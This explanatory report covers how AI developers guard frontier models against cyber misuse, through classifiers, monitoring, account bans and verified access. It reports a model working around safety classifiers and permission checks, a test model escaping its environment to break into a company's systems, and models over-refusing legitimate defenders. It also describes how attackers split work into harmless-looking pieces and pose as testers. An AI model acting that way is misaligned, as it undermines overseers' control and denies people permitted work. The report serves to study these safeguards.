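Running classifiers alongside trained refusals helps most when the two fail on different requests. If each misses one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same wordings, one in ten gets through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

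A classifier is also a check on the model's own conduct. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. These cases and some related lapses made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but they still give a developer a reason not to rely on the model's training alone.

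### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Suppose attackers send 1,000 of a million requests about computer security. At one threshold, the classifier might catch 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones, which stops 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to catch 99%, the classifier might wrongly block 5%. The change stops 90 more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

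The figures are invented, but attackers probably are a small minority of real users, so small changes in the threshold affect many innocent people. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the extra 90 attackers would have gained. Almost anyone would accept it to prevent 90 working exploits for Chrome, but very few would accept it to keep 90 people from learning which ports on a server are open.

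Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users. The margin catches harmful requests that look innocent and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who finds a wording that slightly lowers a request's score will reach only the probably harmless material next to the threshold, and would need a much better jailbreak to get an exploit written.

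According to Anthropic, Fable 5's new classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but the blocks are spread unevenly. The classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when outside testers counted refusals as wrong answers.

Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that better separates attackers from everyone else. The June retraining doesn't look like such an improvement, because the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The September version looks better. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of its test set of harmful examples while blocking significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. However, part of that gain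 came from a change in the policy on what to block, and a classifier with full marks on a test may still have weaknesses that the test can't detect. Anthropic also kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

Anthropic has also updated its safeguards for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that many fewer harmless biology requests trigger the classifier after the update.

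### Anthropic's four categories

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the policy behind its cyber classifiers. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water plant through its computers | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; moving from one compromised machine to others on the network | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
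| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public internet; finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a known vulnerability; analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers much more than defenders, are plainly criminal, or could do very great harm. It concedes that defenders regularly do some of them, such as evading antivirus software. The list also includes command-and-control servers, so Fable 5 should refuse to help build much of what Cobalt Strike provides to licensed penetration testers.

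The high-risk category covers most of a penetration tester's job. Anthropic writes that, as with the router exploit, legitimate and harmful cases differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks the whole category for ordinary users and allows some of the work through trusted access, a programme that gives verified users a model with fewer cyber restrictions.

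The researcher in Ohio is slightly better off. Fable 5 should help repair the router's login page once someone has found the flaw, but it should not write the exploit that the researcher would use to persuade the manufacturer to take the report seriously. Incident response, which the Wassenaar members exempted in 2017, is on the benign list.

### A boundary that moves with other models

Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 only from "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, its term for finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. It does not try to block the rest, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasons that if an attacker can get the same result from another model, blocking Fable 5 mostly hinders the people who would have fixed the flaw.

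The boundary therefore moves whenever a rival releases a better model, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common Java logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

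The main argument for a moving boundary is that a fixed one would soon block things that anyone could do elsewhere. But the boundary mostly moves towards allowing more, and the least restrictive capable model strongly influences where it ends up. If one developer releases a strong bug-finding model without safeguards, the others can cite it as a reason to relax theirs. A boundary based on what is available elsewhere also ignores price and convenience. Two models may both find a flaw, but an attacker will care if one does it for a tenth of the cost.

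The rule is also difficult to build into a classifier. When a user asks Fable 5 to search a program for flaws, nobody knows what it will find, so the classifier cannot check whether another model would have found it. Anthropic has to rely on observable features of the request. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, as Opus 5 already did. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers more often have to work without the source.

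Anthropic justified this change by who usually does each kind of work. It did not cite the progress of rival models, though its test results would have supported that reason too. On one test, Mythos 5.1 produced a crash or something worse in 78.7% of trials and the less restricted Opus 5 did so in 79.4%, so blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws of that kind would have withheld very little. The two models differed much more at writing exploits, which Anthropic still blocks on Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 programs in the test, and Opus 5 took full control of only four.

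### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic launched them on the same day at the same price, but offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners, mostly organisations that defend important software, and lifted its cyber restrictions for them. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists, with the biology restrictions off and the cyber restrictions on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one underlying model, and vetted organisations can apply for the Mythos version.

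The two versions perform similarly on most work. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so they have had the same refusal training. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 still wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. Refusal training evidently doesn't prevent that kind of exploit writing, so the restriction on Fable 5 must come almost entirely from the classifiers and whatever else Anthropic runs outside the model. The trained refusals matter more for openly malicious requests, which Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still turns down about as often as other recent Claude models. Anyone who stole the weights would get the trained refusals but not the classifiers.

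Anthropic also sells the model's abilities in a narrower product, Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Since September it has run on Mythos-class models, and every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can buy it. These customers benefit from the unrestricted model's skill but cannot instruct it freely. A seller of exploit kits could build a similar product, but the buyer could take it apart.

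### What the weaker model can do

Handing users over to a weaker model still gives honest ones something useful, but it protects the public only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous work. Opus 4.8 was a sensible choice by that standard, because users whom the classifiers divert to it lose most of the exploit writing but little of the bug finding. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. On a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

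At launch, Anthropic said that flagged requests would go to its most recent Opus model. By September that was Opus 5, but in most products Fable 5.1 still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. A possible reason is that Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of its attempts in the Firefox test, so sending requests to it would have given users much of the help that the classifiers had withheld. Opus 5 also sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

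*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic tried to limit Opus 5's hacking ability by keeping cybersecurity tasks out of its training. The model was still about six times as successful as Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test. This somewhat supports Moussouris's argument that skill at repairing software can't easily be separated from skill at attacking it, and it helps explain why developers put so much effort into controls outside the model.

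The host chooses whether to tell users about the hand-over. When Fable 5 launched, one of its safeguards made its answers worse, without notice, if someone seemed to be using it to develop a competing frontier model. Users objected strongly. The next day Anthropic announced that it would openly hand such requests to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. So a host can change how a released model behaves for everyone within about two days, and customers may not notice.

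### How OpenAI's design differs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model with this rating can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's classifiers resemble Anthropic's. A fast first stage identifies conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model, the "safety reasoner", compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk material.

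Anthropic's published design for Fable 5 mostly varies the restrictions around the model, while OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on what it knows about the account. OpenAI trained Astra with two refusal boundaries. The standard one allows a good deal of dual-use work. The stricter one rules out most of it and applies to accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. The same request can therefore get a helpful answer on one account and a refusal on another, even though both use the same model weights.

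Verified defenders can apply for a third level, Daybreak Blue, which raised Astra's success at writing proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92% of test tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, written shortly before the release, describes a plan to give advanced cyber work to a group of testers first and open Daybreak Blue afterwards.

OpenAI also sets a different limit for ordinary users, based on the scale of the work as well as its type. Its classifiers restrict "scaled agentic vulnerability research and chained exploit development", so a user can check one program for flaws but can't run agents across thousands of programs. This limit doesn't change when a rival releases a new model, but the host has to be able to see how much a user is doing.

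Users can hide that by splitting their questions across conversations. An attacker could ask in one conversation how the router's memory is laid out, in another why a long username crashes the login page, and in a third, from a different account, how to calculate an address. OpenAI's threat analysis includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful whole. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time is unlikely to detect this.

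## Monitoring use and withdrawing access

An attacker may split the router job across several conversations, and the host can catch this only if it has kept the earlier ones. It has to store requests and answers, record who sent each request, and search for patterns that don't appear in any single request. Once it finds an attacker, it can cut off their access.

### Finding a pattern across many requests

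Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask all of these questions in an ordinary week, but they look more suspicious when they concern the same company and come from someone who doesn't work there.

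Attackers also spread their work over several accounts, so the host has to link those accounts. Investigators can look for accounts that share a payment card or a network address, or that paste in the same text. In some influence operations, Anthropic found operators reusing nearly identical instruction files across hundreds of sessions.

Anthropic first searches for misuse with software, and people then do the rest of the work. The software includes its cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise known malicious code. Leads also come from intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. A tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group, for example, led the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber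 misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than this, but the analysis covered only the cases with enough detail to study.

A host can often warn the victims too, because an attacker who has a model do the hacking usually has to tell it what to attack.

A host can withdraw access from one user or from all of them. Banning an account takes effect at the next request and affects only that user. Changing a safeguard, such as the classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026, affects every user at once. The host can also take the whole model offline, as Anthropic did worldwide with Fable 5 that month after the US export order, but then honest users lose access too. A host can do any of these without the court order that Fortra needed.

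### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case of monitoring involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

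The group built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets the model write and run software. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They used many accounts and a private network that hid where the connections came from.

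Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one sequence from Anthropic's report, Claude spends one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in. The human operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

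An automated system flagged the activity in mid-September, and human investigators took over at once. Anthropic says the system flagged the activity because it was sustained. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that December that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

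By then the group had broken into a handful of the targets. At one technology company it had Claude search the databases and sort what it found by intelligence value. Anthropic's report also describes a database theft in which Claude extracted password data, created a backdoor user account that would let the group back in, and downloaded the results. Evidence suggests the group then handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the Claude accounts would not have closed a backdoor in a victim's system or recovered any data.

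Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active during the investigation. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers, started work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks, and shared technical details with partners, including other AI developers. It told the public on 13 November.

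At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had used a hidden network, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and falsely claimed to be doing defensive testing. Magaziner replied that a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. But that would flag nearly every defender, and the investigators would have had to find GTG-1002 among them.

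### What outsiders questioned

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's network addresses or file signatures, so that other organisations can check their own systems. Anthropic published none, and Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they had been victims too. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, and added that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described.

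Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs that had agreements with it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. This helps those organisations, but a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement would have to hope that Anthropic had already noticed the attack on it and sent a warning.

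Others doubted how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, asked which tasks it had sped up and how often people had to step in. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where someone was likely to see them, and suspected that they wanted the publicity. A day after releasing its public summary, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

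Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its models as powerful and its monitoring as effective. Doubts about how much the AI contributed are reasonable, but they matter less for judging the monitoring, because they don't affect the timeline and a company trying to look good would be unlikely to invent a two-week delay and several successful break-ins.

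### Attackers who use other people's accounts

Anthropic's next major collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of these cases shows that a ban can be badly suited to the problem.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist wrote a scanner that searched published software packages for API keys that companies had left in by mistake. For a month, a proxy program switched between the stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list, and stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. The activist then built a dark-web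 service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

When a host disables a stolen key, it cuts off a paying customer who was at worst careless, and the thief moves on to another key. Identity checks don't help much either, because the key's owner has already passed them.

Brokers also sell stolen keys to unofficial resellers, who replace each key as it runs out. Some banned users return with new accounts, foreign phone numbers and software that hides their location. People also use fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a rival model on the original model's answers. Bans have some effect because getting around them takes time and money, but a ban applies to an account, and the person behind it can usually get another.

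Attackers have also become fast. Some suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. Monitoring that takes days will usually be too late to protect such a group's first victims, although it can protect later ones.

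Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the period. That is encouraging, since those models have the strictest safeguards and monitoring, but it isn't very strong evidence. Fable 5 was released to the public less than three months before the period ended, and was offline for part of that time. A report of this kind also includes only the misuse that the company found.

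### The cost of keeping logs

Before Fable 5, eligible business customers could use Claude under "zero data retention", meaning that Anthropic did not store their requests or Claude's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists safety investigations and legal duties as the exceptions.

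A thirty-day retention period would have covered the two weeks it took to detect GTG-1002, and just about covered the French-speaking activist's month of activity. If an attacker works more slowly, the early records can be deleted before investigators see them, unless the activity is flagged in time to preserve them.

Many companies disliked the data retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that it overrode their existing zero-retention agreements, with no way to opt out. The Free Press Journal reported that Microsoft kept Fable 5 out of its employees' coding assistant while its lawyers studied the terms. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, privacy rules had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models.

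These companies had good reason to worry. Anyone who uses Fable 5 to look for flaws in their own software sends Anthropic the code, and the answers describe unfixed flaws. Thirty days of such traffic from thousands of companies would be very valuable to a thief, as Hacking Team's customer and exploit data turned out to be. The rule also kept a strong defensive tool away from banks and hospitals, which criminals attack constantly. This is a milder form of the 2015 complaint that a control on misuse can burden defenders, although Anthropic could change its own rule within months.

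In August 2026 Anthropic still called data retention "essential" to catching attacks that span several requests, and admitted that it could lose business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the data stays on the customer's own systems, or with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal, not the text.

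Anthropic changed its approach in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic, and any warning goes to the customer's staff for review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 for their internal work with no retention. Classifiers still check their requests as they arrive, and 30-day retention remains the default for everyone else.

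This should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen key, because the bank wants to know and can tell which traffic is its own. It would work badly if the customer were a front company for attackers, since they would receive the warning. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing carefully who is eligible, and most front companies would struggle to pass for a large bank. Linking accounts may be harder, because an attack that uses keys from five companies could leave only a fifth of its traces in each company's storage.

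### What a single developer can't see

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If an attacker asks one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the exploit, each developer sees only half of the work. The French-speaking activist already worked with findings from several AI models. Developers can partly fill this gap by exchanging account details and technical indicators, as Anthropic did with other labs after the 2025 campaign, but nobody can monitor a model that an attacker runs on a private computer.

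A company that finds an intruder in its network can see commands and files but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model produced them. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it happened on Anthropic's own platform. As of February 2026, the US government had no systematic way to identify whether an attack had relied on new AI abilities.

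This also limits what anyone can learn from the developers' figures. If Anthropic bans twice as many accounts next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. A drop in bans may mean that attackers have given up or moved to another model.

### The exploit remains after the ban

Suppose an attacker splits the router job across three accounts with the same host. On Friday the attacker uses the third account to get a working exploit from the model and saves it on a laptop.

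The following Thursday, the host's investigators link the three accounts, ban them, and adjust the classifier so that nobody can get the same exploit in the same way. The next day, the attacker runs the saved file against 10,000 routers.

Banning an attacker's account doesn't stop an attack that uses an exploit kit already built with the model. The host controls every use of the model, but it has no control over the kit, which runs without the model and so never contacts the host. The attacker can copy it or sell it, like any other exploit kit, to someone who has never had an account.

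If the logs still contain the exploit, the host can send it to the router's maker, as the researcher in Ohio would, and the maker can prepare a fix. But if only half of the routers' owners have installed the fix three months later, the attacker can still use the exploit on the remaining routers.

In 2026, a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates used Claude to search around the clock for flaws in the software of network devices and security products. Claude wrote exploits, tested them on laboratory copies and revised them until they worked. The team added the finished exploits to its private collection. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. The team targeted about 50 organisations before Anthropic banned its accounts. The ban stopped the team from using Claude to add to the collection, but could not remove the exploits already in it.

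An attacker who needs the model throughout an operation loses more when access is withdrawn. GTG-1002 relied on Claude to move through networks and sort stolen data, so it lost most of its capacity to operate when it lost its accounts. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Without a model, that group would have to rebuild the malware by hand, and its existing malware would become less useful as defenders learned to recognise it.

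Exploits similarly lose their value as owners install fixes, but a zero-day can remain useful until somebody else discovers the flaw. When a request involves a zero-day, the host's best chance to prevent harm is to refuse before the model writes anything, but that is also when the host has the least evidence about who is asking.

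## Telling defenders from attackers

When someone asks a model for an exploit, the host usually has little to go on besides the request and an account. Premise 3 is that the host can use these to separate harmful from defensive use well enough to make the effort worthwhile. This is unusually hard in computer security because defenders and attackers do mostly the same work in the same order.

To repair the router, someone has to find the unchecked username, prove that a long one can be used to take over the device, and rewrite the code. An attacker needs only the first two steps, and can use the third to find the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old version. The owner's permission is usually in a contract or an email that the host never sees. A user can paste the contract into the conversation, but the host can't easily tell a real one from a forgery.

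*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a series of requests to a model that starts as defence and ends as attack. The first is to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, the second is to look for common security vulnerabilities, and the third is to also write an exploit for each one. The fourth is to do all this, then find vulnerable machines on the internet and attack them. Either a company checking its own product or a thief who had stolen the code could send any of the first three.

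They also gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, including collecting password files and deleting the logs. All three refused the version whose introduction stated malicious intent and complied with the other, so an attacker could get their help with these actions by not stating that intent.

Linder and colleagues conclude that a host should ignore a request's stated purpose and judge its technical content. They would score how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much skill the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This is sensible, but the scores don't identify attackers. The host would use them to decide whether to help everyone who might send a given request, so its refusals will always turn away some defenders.

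### An example with invented numbers

In the earlier invented case, 1,000 of 1,000,000 security requests are malicious. At the stricter threshold, the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore stops 990 malicious requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 49,950 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

The classifier is good, and most of its blocks are wrong only because attackers are rare. If 1% of requests were malicious, about 17% of blocks would be correct.

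With a 5% error rate, someone who sends 20 security requests in a day has a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably cluster by type of work, so a malware analyst would be wrongly blocked far more often than a web developer.

These numbers change if the host verifies users first. Suppose verified users send 60% of the legitimate requests and 2% of the malicious ones, which come from attackers who stole a verified account or lied on the application. The host relaxes the classifier for verified users, so that it wrongly blocks 0.5% of their legitimate requests but catches only half of their malicious ones. The classifier stays the same for everyone else.

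| | Legitimate requests | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 999,000 | 1,000 | 49,950 | 990 | 10 |
| With verification: verified users | 599,400 | 20 | 2,997 | 10 | 10 |
| With verification: everyone else | 399,600 | 980 | 19,980 | 970 | 10 |
| With verification: total | 999,000 | 1,000 | 22,977 | 980 | 20 |

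Wrong blocks fall by more than half, while missed attacks double from 10 to 20. The additional missed attacks may be the most serious, because verified users can ask for more, but the host has a verified name to investigate. The classifier still blocks 5% of requests from legitimate users who haven't verified themselves.

### How often safeguards block defenders

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this counts every hand-over to the weaker model, including the justified ones, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted, not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom rarely ask about security. If a tenth of sessions concerned security and all the triggers occurred in them, nearly half of those sessions could have been interrupted.

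SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who complained that Fable 5 refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another experienced security researcher, said that just asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Such complaints don't show how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because people tend to post only about the failures. But Anthropic had also described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal".

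According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocks harmless work less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The small gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on scientific computing does not measure how often the safeguards interrupt security work.

False-positive figures leave out many of the defenders with the strongest grounds for complaint. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use. When Fable 5 refuses to write an exploit for a licensed penetration tester, the classifier has worked as intended, so the refusal isn't counted. A developer could reduce its false-positive rate to zero and still refuse every penetration tester who asks for an exploit.

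### A measured study of refusals

The best direct measurement comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Overall, three models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

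Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. They refused half of the requests that contained both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation. Students may have claimed authorisation mainly when asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and resubmitted the requests. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model sometimes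 answers a request that it refused the first time.

Treating a claim of authorisation as suspicious, as the models did, has some basis. An honest administrator has little reason to tell a piece of software that the work is legitimate, while someone planning a jailbreak has a strong reason to, and the GTG-1002 group made this claim. If attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do, the claim is weak evidence of an attack. In this competition, however, everyone who made the claim was telling the truth, and the models had no way to check it.

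The models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals along with outright ones, so the 12.2% is not a reliable estimate for current systems. The study also measured the models' own refusals, so it provides little evidence about the separate classifiers that do most of the blocking on Fable 5. But the difficulty with unverified claims remains, and it is the main reason developers now check identity outside the conversation.

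### The safety penalty during an incident

David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, defines the "safety penalty" as the friction that arises when safeguards built to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work (*The safety penalty*, 2026). An analyst whose model refuses to explain a piece of malware has to analyze it by hand, while the attacker who wrote it loses no time.

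His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards removed escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, and finished the analysis after a delay.

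Hugging Face runs open-weight models as its business, but a hospital in the same position would probably have had no other model to switch to. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it's a fairly damaging example because incident response was one of the activities that Wassenaar's members had to exempt in 2017.

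### Moussouris's objection and the developers' reply

After the government lifted its export order and Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, Moussouris argued that private safeguards were now causing the same harm as the old export rule. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she calls the order an own goal and the new safeguards "friendly fire". The retrained classifier flags routine coding and debugging, which she considers the daily work of defence.

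She doesn't think the safeguards are entirely voluntary either. She argues that every American developer is now under pressure to block too much, so that the government won't single it out for export controls of its own. Her other precedent is from the 1990s, when US rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption that made data easier to steal. She would keep some safeguards and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

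The developers accept much of the diagnosis. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models "block most cyber work" and that defenders need the strongest capabilities too. Anthropic is keeping the public models conservative while it reduces false positives, and giving verified defenders separate access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, written before Fable 5's release, called making safeguards "both strong and precise enough" a major challenge.

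Another reply, made by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is that users were never going to get an unrestricted Mythos, and that without safeguards they would have had the weaker Opus model all the time instead of in about 5% of cases. This is a good answer for a programmer who is occasionally blocked, but much less useful to a penetration tester, whose work falls mostly within that 5%.

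Moussouris's comparison is right about who bears the burden, but the burden is smaller than it would have been under the 2015 BIS proposal. That proposal would have required the researcher in Ohio to get a licence before sending an exploit to Taiwan, even one written by hand. A classifier only withholds one company's help in writing it. The researcher can still write the exploit by hand or with another tool, and send it to anyone the law allows.

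### Anthropic's verification programme

Trusted access is the developers' main answer to the identification problem, because it lets them investigate a user before any request arrives.

When Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 partner organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. In June it added 150 organisations from 15 countries, in industries such as power and healthcare, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports.

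The project helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That is a large benefit, but finding vulnerabilities only protects people once someone fixes them, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October it merged the two into a programme with three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

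| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration; account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work; background checks; company-controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
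| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The Red Team security controls and more; in-depth review with the US government | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models. Moussouris wrote in the summer that most of the organisations needing help would "never qualify for Mythos access". That part of her objection is now out of date, because a bug bounty hunter with a passport and a paid account can apply for access and may get an answer in two days. Anthropic still forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

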